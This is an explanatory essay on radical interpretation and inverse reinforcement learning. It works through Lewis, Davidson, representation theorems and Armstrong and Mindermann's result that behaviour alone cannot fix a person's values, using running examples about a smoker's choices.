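The words "whatever evidence she received" cover all the evidence Mara could receive, most of which she never will. If we tell her that the shop has run out of milk and she goes anyway, we can drop the idea that she was going only for milk. Elliott's example of a response that may never be tested is a man who is afraid of clowns because he would run from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. The principle also connects a person's states at different times. An interpretation of Mara this morning has to make sense of what she would do this afternoon after any news she might hear in between, and of what she would be doing now if yesterday had gone differently.

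Lewis called this picture oversimplified. It leaves out intentions, for example, and it assumes that a person's basic values never change. He also expected many interpretations to satisfy the principle, and he added further principles about what a person can reasonably believe and want.

### One umbrella, two interpretations

A small example shows how much the principle can leave open. Mara takes an umbrella to work, and the interpreter considers two readings of her:

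| | Probability of rain | Gain from umbrella if it rains | Cost of umbrella if it stays dry | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Reading B | 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6 |

Under reading A, Mara expects rain, and having an umbrella in the rain matters to her exactly as much as not carrying one on a dry day. Under reading B, she expects a dry day but hates getting wet, so having an umbrella in the rain matters to her sixteen times as much as not carrying one on a dry day. Taking the umbrella is the better choice by the same margin under both readings.

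The agreement extends to all her other choices that depend on the weather. We get reading B from reading A by multiplying the value of everything that can happen in the rain by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the value of everything that can happen on a dry day by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In general, for any act *a* and any state of the world *s*:

*U*<sub>B</sub>(*a*, *s*) = *U*<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *s*) × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) / *P*<sub>B</sub>(*s*)

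If reading B makes a state less probable, it makes the outcomes in that state matter proportionally more. Probability times value is therefore the same on both readings in every state, and so is each action's expected value, which is the sum of these products. This would still be true if Mara could also wear a raincoat, call a taxi or stay at home.

New evidence does not separate the readings, because they still predict the same choice. Suppose Mara wakes to a clear sky, and that clear skies are six times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one (0.6 against 0.1). On reading A, her probability of rain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the umbrella's advantage becomes 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. On reading B, the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the advantage becomes 0.04 × 4 − 0.96 × 0.25 = −0.08. She leaves the umbrella at home on both readings. The margins differ, but the best act is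 the same, because given the evidence *e*, every expected value on reading B is the corresponding value on reading A multiplied by the same positive number, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*e*)/*P*<sub>B</sub>(*e*), which is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 here.

The construction assumes that each state has a probability above zero on both readings, that Mara's acts do not affect the weather, and that the probability of the evidence in each state is the same on both readings. If she took a clear sky as a sign of a dry day on reading A and as no sign of anything on reading B, we could soon tell the readings apart from her choices.

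The most questionable assumption is that the value of things can vary with the weather by any amount. We could offer Mara a choice between ten euros if it rains and ten euros if it stays dry. If ten euros are worth the same to her in any weather, she will bet on rain if reading A is true and on a dry day if reading B is true, so one choice shows which reading is right. Reading B can still be true only if ten euros are worth sixteen times as much to her in the rain. That is a strange thing to believe about anyone, but neither her choices nor what she says refutes it. If she says that it will probably rain, an interpreter determined to keep reading B can conclude that she is insincere or that he has misunderstood "probably".

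### What a representation theorem would give the interpreter

Decision theorists have proved several results, called representation theorems, that seem to solve this problem. Each theorem assumes that a person's preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms. One typical axiom is that if she prefers quitting to cutting down, and cutting down to carrying on, she prefers quitting to carrying on. The theorem shows that if her preferences meet all the axioms, there are a probability function and a value function such that she prefers one thing to another exactly when its expected value, calculated from those functions, is higher.

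If there were only one such pair of functions, an interpreter who knew Mara's preferences could calculate her beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think this is the best argument for the possibility of radical interpretation. If, in addition, having certain beliefs and desires is nothing more than being representable in this way, they write that the interpreter "simply cannot fail".

Davidson and Lewis both had in mind Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem. The theory is about preferences between propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. The value of a piece of news is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is not news and has the value 0.

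But the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem does not deliver a single pair. Apart from the choice of a unit, preferences fix only the *product* of a proposition's probability and its value. Given one pair that represents Mara's preferences, we can pick a number *c* and get another:

*P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (1 + *c* × *U*(*X*))

*U*′(*X*) = *U*(*X*) / (1 + *c* × *U*(*X*))

The bracket cancels when we multiply the two, so the product stays the same. The order of the values stays the same too, as long as the bracket is always positive. Suppose Mara is about to try nicotine patches, and take *c* = 0.25:

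| What the patches do | *P* | *U* | *P*′ | *U*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the craving | 0.3 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Make her ill | 0.3 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

She ranks every piece of news about the patches in the same order on both interpretations. This includes mixed news, such as that the patches won't make her ill, which is worth 0.86 on the original interpretation and 0.71 on the new one. Both values fall between the value of hearing that the patches work and that of hearing that they do nothing. But on the new interpretation she thinks the patches are more likely to work than to do nothing, instead of the reverse, and she dreads being ill twice as much.

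Jeffrey's theory uses more data than the umbrella example did, so it leaves less open, and a single number *c* now governs all the changes. Suppose that on reading A, Mara values a wet day with the umbrella at 1 and a dry day without it at 2. Rescaling turns these values into 4 and 0.5, so the two readings differ on which she would rather hear had happened. An interpreter who knew that preference could choose between the readings, but Mara's choices between acts can't reveal it because she can't choose the weather.

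If there were no limit to how good or how bad outcomes could be, the bracket could stay positive only for *c* = 0, and the interpretation would be unique. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such preferences and see no reason why anyone should need them to have beliefs.

### The three-way objection

They then argue that the difficulty is general. An interpreter who relies on any existing theorem will either fail to single out the right interpretation, use a method that doesn't apply to ordinary people, or need information he can't get from the physical facts. They assume throughout that there is a truth about what Karla believes and wants, and ask whether the interpreter could deduce it.

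An interpreter who uses Jeffrey's theory cannot single out the right interpretation. For Davidson, this problem affects meanings as well as beliefs. Suppose that two probability functions both represent Karla's preferences. One gives her sentence *s*<sub>1</sub> a probability of 0.6 and *s*<sub>2</sub> a probability of 0.4, and the other swaps the two numbers. If she holds a sentence true when its probability is above 0.5, she holds *s*<sub>1</sub> true according to the first function and *s*<sub>2</sub> true according to the second. An interpreter who wants most of what she holds true to *be* true will then assign her words different meanings, depending on which function he happened to pick.

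The statistician Leonard Savage obtained a unique probability function in 1954 by imposing stronger conditions. One is that for every consequence there is an act that brings it about in every state of the world and is exactly as desirable as the consequence. A condition like this would settle the umbrella case, since it provides something with the same value in any weather. But many of the acts it requires are impossible. If Karla thinks that a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she needs preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether that happens or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. A more recent version of the theorem needs only two acts of this type, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. Hardly anyone would have beliefs if having them required such preferences.

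Other theorists add information instead. James Joyce supplements Jeffrey's preferences with facts about which propositions the person is more confident in. This yields a unique probability function, but Karla's confidence is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". The interpreter can easily offer Karla chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but a choice that would reveal which *conditional* she prefers is much harder to devise. Davidson's interpreter could present her with the sentences, but he would first have to recognise her word for "if". He couldn't define Bradley's "if" using the Sheffer stroke, which yields only connectives that form sentences whose truth depends solely on the truth of their parts.

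Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that a future theorem could do better, because its conditions would have to be weak enough for everyone with beliefs and desires to meet them, yet strong enough to determine what those beliefs and desires are. They don't claim to have shown that this is impossible.

### Elliott's reply

Elliott answers that this was never Lewis's theory. Lewis said that decision theory captures the core of how we ordinarily understand people, but he didn't say that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires. A person can also conform to decision theory without satisfying the axioms of a theorem within it. Some axioms of Bolker's theorem, such as the one requiring infinitely many propositions, are there to make the proof work, and Karl could maximise expected value perfectly without meeting them.

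Lewis did not think Karl maximises anything perfectly. He said that our ordinary psychology credits people with "a modicum of rationality", and warned against interpreting them as more rational than they are. For him, the best interpretation is the one that best fits what we expect of normal, fallible people. So Mara can buy cigarettes against her better judgment and still have beliefs and desires that an interpreter could identify. This seems a good answer to the charge that the method applies only to ideal agents, at least as a defence of Lewis.

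Elliott also rejects the idea that Lewis's interpreter would read preferences off choices. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path and another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other rider move, and least of all to stop. We might test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping by removing the option of changing lanes. But Karl would have to learn that he can't change lanes, and he might infer that the other cyclist can't either. Then he would stop, although he preferred carrying on before he learned this. We can infer his preferences from what he would choose from a shorter list of options only if we keep track of what he learns when the list changes, which is why the principle of fit is about responses to evidence.

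Elliott argues that the interpreter can work out what Karl believes without first knowing what Karl has experienced or which options Karl thinks he has. Critics assume that the interpreter must start with this information, which he cannot have. For Lewis, these are further unknowns, which the interpreter solves for together with Karl's beliefs and desires. What reaches Karl's senses and how his body moves both constrain the solution. Lewis only sketched how this would work, but the approach is not circular.

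Elliott accepts that underdetermination remains. He thinks the real lesson of the representation theorems is that even a perfectly rational person's preferences usually fail to determine her beliefs and desires. Underdetermination is a bigger problem for Davidson, because his procedure relies on Jeffrey's theory and has to produce a list of sentences held true before it can assign any meanings. Lewis expected the principle of fit to allow several interpretations and relied on his further principles to choose among them. He thought, for instance, that we could not make sense of someone with a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

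An interpreter with such principles can reject reading B, because people don't normally value ten euros sixteen times as much when it rains. He is probably right about Mara, but he has to rely on a general view of what people are like, because her own choices fit both readings equally well.

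## Why perfect prediction can leave opposite values standing

Both readings of why Mara took her umbrella assume that she wanted to stay dry and that she does whatever is best given her beliefs. Without the second assumption, an interpreter can't tell whether she wanted to stay dry or get wet. She would also take the umbrella if she wanted to get wet and always acted against her own wishes.

Most people act against some of their wishes, though few act against all of them, and Mara may do so every evening. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a person's wants without assuming anything about how well she pursues them. Their work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. Their question applies directly to Mara's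 predictor because they assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly and knows how her surroundings work, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

### Policies, planners and rewards

A *policy*, written π, describes what an agent does in every situation. Mara's policy takes "at the shop on a weekday evening" and returns "buy a pack". A situation can include her whole history, and an action can be a remark, so the policy also covers everything she would say and to whom. It contains about as much information as the extended predictor in the argument from complete dispositions.

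The reward function *R* represents what Mara wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of a situation and an action.

A *planner*, *p*, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of Mara's rationality, along with her forgetfulness, habits and weakness of will. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that collects the most reward. A planner that includes Mara's weakness of will returns a policy that collects less, because her resolve fails at about seven in the evening.

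A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with Mara's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair a decomposition of the policy. The observer knows π and wants to know *R*. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So even an observer who knows everything Mara does and would do can't rule out any reward function.

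This looks like a cheat, since a planner that ignores its input isn't planning. But the difficulty doesn't depend on that planner. Suppose Mara faces only one decision, whether to buy a pack, and there are only two candidate reward functions. One gives 1 for buying and −1 for not buying, and the other gives the reverse. Then only four planners are possible:

| Planner | If she wants to smoke | If she wants to quit |
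|---|---|---|
| Does what she wants | Buys | Doesn't buy |
| Does the opposite | Doesn't buy | Buys |
| Always buys | Buys | Buys |
| Never buys | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

When Mara buys, four of the eight possible pairs fit her choice. She wants to smoke in two of them and to quit in the other two, so an observer who began by treating all eight pairs as equally likely is as unsure as before about which she wants.

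He can do better if he has a view about which planners are likely. Suppose he gives "does what she wants" a probability of 0.7, "always buys" 0.2 and the other two 0.05 each. Then Mara would buy with probability 0.9 if she wanted to smoke and 0.25 if she wanted to quit, so her purchase favours wanting to smoke by 3.6 to 1. If he instead thinks that most smokers buy out of habit and swaps the 0.7 and the 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1, and he learns almost nothing from the purchase about what she wants. He can't work out from her purchase which set of probabilities to start from.

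Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They call a premise a *normative assumption* if it concerns what counts as rational or valuable and observation alone cannot supply it. The numbers in the previous paragraph are normative assumptions.

### Three strange readings and a mirror image

The theorem says that compatible pairs exist for every reward function, but some pairs are especially easy to construct. Let *p*<sub>g</sub> be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Let *R*<sub>π</sub> be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever Mara would do and 0 to everything else. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs, which they call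 degenerate:

| Pair | What it implies about Mara |
|---|---|
| (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), where *p*<sub>π</sub> always returns π | She wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine |
| (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>) | She wants to do exactly what she does, at every moment |
| (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>) | She hates everything she does and always picks what she hates |

All three predict Mara perfectly. But suppose she lets an AI system run her evenings by maximising whatever reward function it infers for her. If it infers *R*<sub>π</sub>, it will buy the cigarettes. If it infers −*R*<sub>π</sub>, it will do anything except what Mara would have done, so it will leave the pack at the shop and may throw out the cigarettes at home. If it infers 0, it will have no reason to do anything.

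Nobody would seriously believe any of these about a friend. The next pair is more troubling because it starts from a reading that people do believe. Take whichever account of Mara you find most sensible and call it (*p*\*, *R*\*). Perhaps she wants to be healthy, plans fairly well, and gives in to temptation when she is close to a cigarette. Then (−*p*\*, −*R*\*) fits as well, because the two minus signs cancel:

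−*p*\*(−*R*\*) = *p*\*(*R*\*) = π

On this reading, Mara wants to ruin her health but usually fails to act on that goal. She eats breakfast, sees her doctor and looks both ways before crossing the road by mistake. She does what she wants only in the evening, at the counter. Telling her sister that she wants to quit is another mistake, because someone with her goals should avoid saying that. Every detail of the sensible account has a counterpart in this one, including how often she gives in to temptation.

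Two opposite readings of the same behavior can both be quite ordinary. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to attract Bob and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens, in which case calling lets him win a large pot and flatters him. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and her reasoning is sound under either one.

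In practice we would look at what Alice does in other hands, such as one where she has seen Bob's cards. This usually works, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it already relies on many normative assumptions. If she folds a winning hand after seeing his cards, we conclude that she wants him to win, without considering that she may always do the opposite of what she wants. They also note that we might be able to distinguish the two cases by the steps of her calculation when we can't by her actions, which would make facts about the brain relevant too.

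### What a wrong reading could cost

An AI system that can't tell these reward functions apart might look for a compromise, a way of acting that isn't too bad whichever of them is right. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a limit on this in 2017, for a system that sees a corrupted version of its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry it over to Mara's case. The *regret* of a policy under *R* is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn and what this one earns:

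Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(π, *R*)

Whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Mara's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, including that one.

The reason is again that putting a minus sign on a reward function turns its best policy into its worst. Let *M* be the largest possible regret, and let *R* be a reward function under which some policy reaches it. The best and worst policies for *R* differ by *M* in expected reward. So whatever the system does, its regret under *R* and its regret under −*R* add up to *M*, and they can't both be smaller than *M*/2. In the single decision about the pack, *M* is 2, the difference between 1 and −1. A system that buys has a regret of 0 if Mara wants to smoke and 2 if she wants to quit. One that tosses a coin has an expected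 regret of 1 either way, and no other rule has a lower worst-case regret.

This is a bound on the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. An observer who is confident that Mara isn't trying to ruin her health can ignore it. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, thought this part added little to Everitt's theorem and the argument about simplicity was the novel and important part.

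### Why preferring the simplest reading may not help

Theorems of this type are common in machine learning and rarely worry anyone. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists choose among them using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits. The mirror image of Mara seems contrived, so this rule may exclude it.

To test this, we need a measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument about the degenerate pairs then has two steps:

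1. No compatible pair is much simpler than the policy. If we have a program for *p* and *R*, we get a program for π by adding an instruction to apply one to the other.
2. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. To describe (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), we take the program for π and add that the planner returns this policy whatever happens and that the reward is zero.

Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits, and the extra instructions for producing a degenerate pair take 200. Each degenerate pair then has a program of at most 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning applies whatever the simplest pair is, so degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. The mirror image of a sensible pair is also about as simple as the original, because producing it takes only an added instruction to reverse two signs.

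They prove this much, assuming a reasonable programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Some such assumption is necessary because anyone could design a language in which the sensible account of Mara is the single symbol "0" and all the others are enormously long.

"About as simple" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every additional bit needed to describe it, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. If the sensible pair were the simplest of all and its mirror image took ten more bits, an observer using Occam's razor would prefer the sensible pair by about a thousand to one. The proof is consistent with this, but also with the reverse, because reversing the signs of the mirror image gives back the original, and the proof doesn't establish which of the two is shorter.

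So it matters a great deal whether the sensible pair is the simplest one or clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is more complex, but they offer this as a conjecture, with some considerations in its favour.

They begin with the complexity of human error. In an experiment by the psychologist Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to describe a person's errors in detail, including how strong this effect is in every situation and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>), Mara never makes a mistake, and under its mirror image everything she does is a mistake.

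They then argue that her policy doesn't contain the map, because people who agree about what someone does can disagree about which parts of it are mistakes. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this only suggestive.

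The NIPS reviewer objected that an earlier draft simply assumed the map of mistakes was complex even for someone who knew the policy. The authors' explanation persuaded the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising slow programs would count against (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>), because the greedy planner has to consult Mara's policy once for every action she might take, but not against (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), which is about as fast as the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs can also be made fast if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code. Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't rule out (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0), whose reward function is already extremely simple, and requiring only the planner to be simple doesn't rule out the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward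 function to be about equally complex would still allow a new degenerate pair that uses the first trick in half of all situations and the second trick in the other half.

### The comparison with physics

One critic thought the argument proves too much, since it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and its laws, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by a reward function and a planner. Physics has degenerate explanations too. In one, the universe began as an empty void, and the only law is that everything which has happened should happen. In another, the initial conditions contain the entire history and the laws do nothing. Both are almost as simple as the simplest explanation, for the same reason as before. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have searched for them for centuries without finishing, yet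 hardly anyone concludes that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

The critic also questioned whether the sensible pair, though complex, is more complex than its rivals. If something in Mara's head works like wants and something else works like planning, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may well include both. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and add a little to it, so applying the razor would give the sensible pair.

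Armstrong replied that a sensible pair lets us calculate both what Mara does and where she goes wrong, so a program for the pair has to contain both. He compared the program to a compressed file of two pictures, which is normally larger than a file of one. The critic answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, since the second picture might be easy to calculate from the first. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but said it would require a simple calculation, which nobody had found. Neither side had a proof, and the conjecture remains open.

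His answer to the physics comparison was that physicists want to know what happens, including what would happen in circumstances that never arise. In Mara's case, the equivalent is her policy, which the observer already has. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could learn all of this, but an observer with unlimited data about Mara would still have to decide which of her actions are mistakes. Armstrong makes a similar argument in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, where he contrasts his purpose with Dennett's. He attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behavior, so an attribution that adds nothing to our predictions can still be right or wrong for his purpose.

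The critic replied that physicists also need the split between laws and initial conditions to work out what would have happened under different initial conditions. Someone else suggested that a good enough predictor could do this without the split, if we described the altered circumstances and had it predict what comes next.

Another participant pointed out a difference that seems more important than any of these. A law of nature takes one state of the world and returns the next, and we can see it do this with many different inputs over the history of the universe. Mara's planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, but we see it do this only once. To learn how it works, we would have to see what she would do if she wanted other things. Her wants may change over the years, but to learn from those changes we would have to know what she wanted at each stage, which is what we were trying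 to find out.

This makes the razor's success in physics a poor guide to how well it will work here, though simplicity can still be useful. The critic described someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives it where others can see, and gives it to charities that do little good. We can explain away each fact separately, or we can suppose that this person wants to *look* as if they care. The second explanation is simpler, so most of us would prefer it. But both explanations already assume someone who broadly pursues what they want. Simplicity seems to work well once we have restricted the candidates to recognisable human beings, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask what entitles us to make that restriction.

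One reader suggested using people's own statements as evidence, such as Mara's remark that she would quit if she were more rational. Armstrong replied that a remark is also an action, and someone has to decide whether it is sincere and what it refers to. Mara's policy already includes all her remarks, so the mirror image fits them all.

### A milder ambiguity

Suppose we fix the planner by assuming that Mara always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Some ambiguity remains, but it is much less troubling. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity different kinds of evidence leave, assuming unlimited data. They call a reward function *partially identifiable* if the evidence narrows it down to a set of candidates without singling one out.

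Whether this matters depends on what we want to do with the answer. Let *f*(*R*) be the evidence that a person with reward function *R* would produce, and let *g*(*R*) be the thing we want to calculate, such as the best action to take for her. If *R*\* is the true reward function, the evidence is good enough for the purpose when, for every candidate *R*′,

*f*(*R*′) = *f*(*R*\*) implies *g*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*\*)

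In words, if the evidence fits two reward functions equally well, both must give the same result where we use them. For example, we can't tell from Mara's choices whether all her rewards are twice as large as we thought. But this doesn't matter, because doubling them wouldn't change any decision we might make for her.

Here is a case in which the evidence is good enough for one purpose and fails for another. An action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance. Say that Mara can enter a raffle in which the prize is either a carton of cigarettes (X) or a course of nicotine patches (Y). One candidate reward function gives 1 to the cigarettes and 0 to the patches, which we can write as (1, 0). Another is (0, 1). Entering is worth the same on both:

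(1, 0): 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

(0, 1): 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

If she could have a coffee worth 0.3 instead, she enters the raffle under either reward function. If the coffee is worth 0.6, she takes the coffee under either one. We could watch her choose between raffles and coffees for a lifetime and predict every choice correctly with either function. Either would also work for a system that only had to decide whether to enter the raffle for her.

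Then the organisers change the rules to let the winner pick the prize. Now (1, 0) predicts that Mara takes the cigarettes, and (0, 1) that she takes the patches. A system that had settled on the wrong pair would pick the opposite of what she wants, even though all its earlier predictions were correct.

The new setting doesn't have to be very different from the old one. Every pair of rewards that adds up to 1 makes the raffle worth 0.5, including extreme ones like (4975.5, −4974.5). If the chance of cigarettes rises from 50% to 51%, the raffle is worth 0.51 on the account (1, 0), but on the extreme account it is worth 0.51 × 4975.5 − 0.49 × 4974.5 = 100. We can get any other value by choosing a suitable pair. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old one's, we can choose any values for the actions and find a reward function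 that produces them while fitting the old behaviour perfectly. The result depends on letting rewards attach to outcomes, as in the raffle. If they attached only to the action of entering, the problem would not arise in this form.

More evidence resolves this ambiguity. A single choice between cigarettes and patches is enough to distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), and so is a raffle with unequal odds. The extended predictor covers such a choice, though Mara's original one may never do so.

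But this doesn't resolve the first ambiguity. Suppose Mara takes the patches when she can pick. She prefers the patches if we assume she does what she wants, and the cigarettes if we assume she does the opposite. The second interpretation also fits what she did with the raffles once we adjust the rest of her rewards in the same way. Adding more situations doesn't help, because the policy π in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers every situation.

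### What more environments and better models can do

Recent work on identifiability mostly follows this division. Researchers can often say exactly what evidence would recover the reward function when the planner is fixed, and the results are encouraging. They need something besides behaviour to recover it if the planner is left open.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, in a single environment, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation, however rich the data. Suppose Mara received five extra points for entering the shop and lost them on leaving. Ignoring any discount for delay, she would gain nothing by going in and out, so the bonus would never show in her behaviour. It also wouldn't change which plan is best for her, so it is mostly harmless.

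Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and older economics research on the same problem. Two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a person's rewards up to a constant, if the observer assumes she is rational. But the environments have to differ in the right way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two layouts of a task where a reward function learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second can fail in the first.

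The proviso about rationality does a lot of the work. Most current methods assume that people are *noisily* rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*R*), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. Suppose Mara chooses tea three times as often as coffee. Then

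β × (*R*(tea) − *R*(coffee)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

If β is 1, tea is better for her by 1.1. If β is 0.1, it is better by 11. If β is −1, it is *worse* by 1.1. Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. Researchers assume that β is positive, which is surely right for nearly everyone, but this is a small normative assumption that doesn't come from the data.

A good fit also doesn't show that the model is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisily rational model can account for any policy that gives every action some chance, and that the reward function it yields need not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust likewise warn that a wrong assumption about the person can fit her behaviour perfectly. Such methods are still useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences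 from 110 million trips in Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most drivers want to reach the place they are driving to, so treating them as roughly rational does little damage. The same assumption might do a lot of damage in a case like Mara's cigarettes.

A person may also still be finding out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from watching such a person, for example a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If he assumes only that her mistakes become negligible on average over time, he can learn that thrillers are her favourite, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes the rest. If he assumes instead that she is noisily rational, meaning she is more likely to choose a film the more she expects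 to like it, and that her expectations become accurate, he can recover much more, because even her rarer choices then carry information about her tastes.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an error in perception. A person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. An observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose a treatment works 20% of the time, and she notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. To her, the treatment seems to work 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose treatment really works 60% of the time, so the observer can only guess which of them is biased.

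An observer can sometimes detect a bias by interfering. Some people overlook failures mainly when they already expect success, which is a form of confirmation bias. If the observer makes the treatment fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, while a person with a strong form of this bias will carry on. The same test can be useless for detecting a fixed bias. If someone misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, a run of failures looks the same to her as to anybody else. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer who only watches could detect confirmation bias.

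This improves on passive watching, and the extended predictor would already have this advantage, since it covers what Mara would do after any run of failures. But the test works because the observer considers only two kinds of person, both of whom try to get what they want, and leaves out anyone who tries to avoid what she wants.

Some researchers have responded by trying to recover less than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with players who respond to each other, where watching one fixed pair of strategies can be too little to identify that function. It aims for a reward function that would lead to nearly the same strategic behaviour. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues ask only that the remaining candidates agree where we use them. This approach is sensible if we are interested in behaviour, but Mara's sister could not use it to decide whether to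 hide the cigarettes.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour, and proposes adding a different kind of evidence, behaviour on tasks where we already know what people want. We might watch Mara play a card game for money, assume that she is trying to win, and learn from her play what her mistakes look like. Then we could look for similar mistakes at the shop. This would rule out the mirror image, and it might help with the craving too. But it works only if we are right that she wants to win at cards and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes about cigarettes.

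## Charity as a rule for choosing between interpretations

We can learn about Mara's mistakes from watching her play cards for money only if she is trying to win, and hardly anyone would doubt that she is. We make assumptions like this about each other all the time. Philosophers have tried to state the rule behind them, which they call charity. Under this rule, an interpreter should, other things being equal, prefer the interpretation on which a person is mostly rational, right or intelligible. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters most, and the answer affects what an interpreter will conclude about Mara.

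### The bubble

Karl sees some banknotes out of reach on one end of a seesaw. He hits the other end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them, presumably because he wants the money. In *Representational Scepticism* (2016), the philosopher Robert Williams develops a stranger interpretation, which Lewis had sketched in 1984. On this interpretation, Karl believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him. He would rather be rich than poor in a world like that. He doesn't mind whether he is rich or poor in an ordinary world, but he is almost certain that he doesn't live in one, so he hits the seesaw.

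Williams calls this the bubble puzzle. In the Imperfect Cognitions interview *The Nature of Representation* (2015), he gives a starker version in which Karl thinks the universe is empty outside his bubble.

We can build such an interpretation for anyone. Suppose Mara sends money to a cousin in Chile. She values its arrival at 10 and its loss at −10, and thinks it will arrive with probability 0.9 and get lost with probability 0.1, so sending it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to her. We now replace all the ordinary worlds in which the same things happen near Mara with a single world that has nothing beyond the bubble. We give this world their combined probability and their average value, weighted by probability. Mara sends the money on both interpretations, but on the new one she believes that she has no cousin, and a bubble in which she has sent the money is worth 8 to her.

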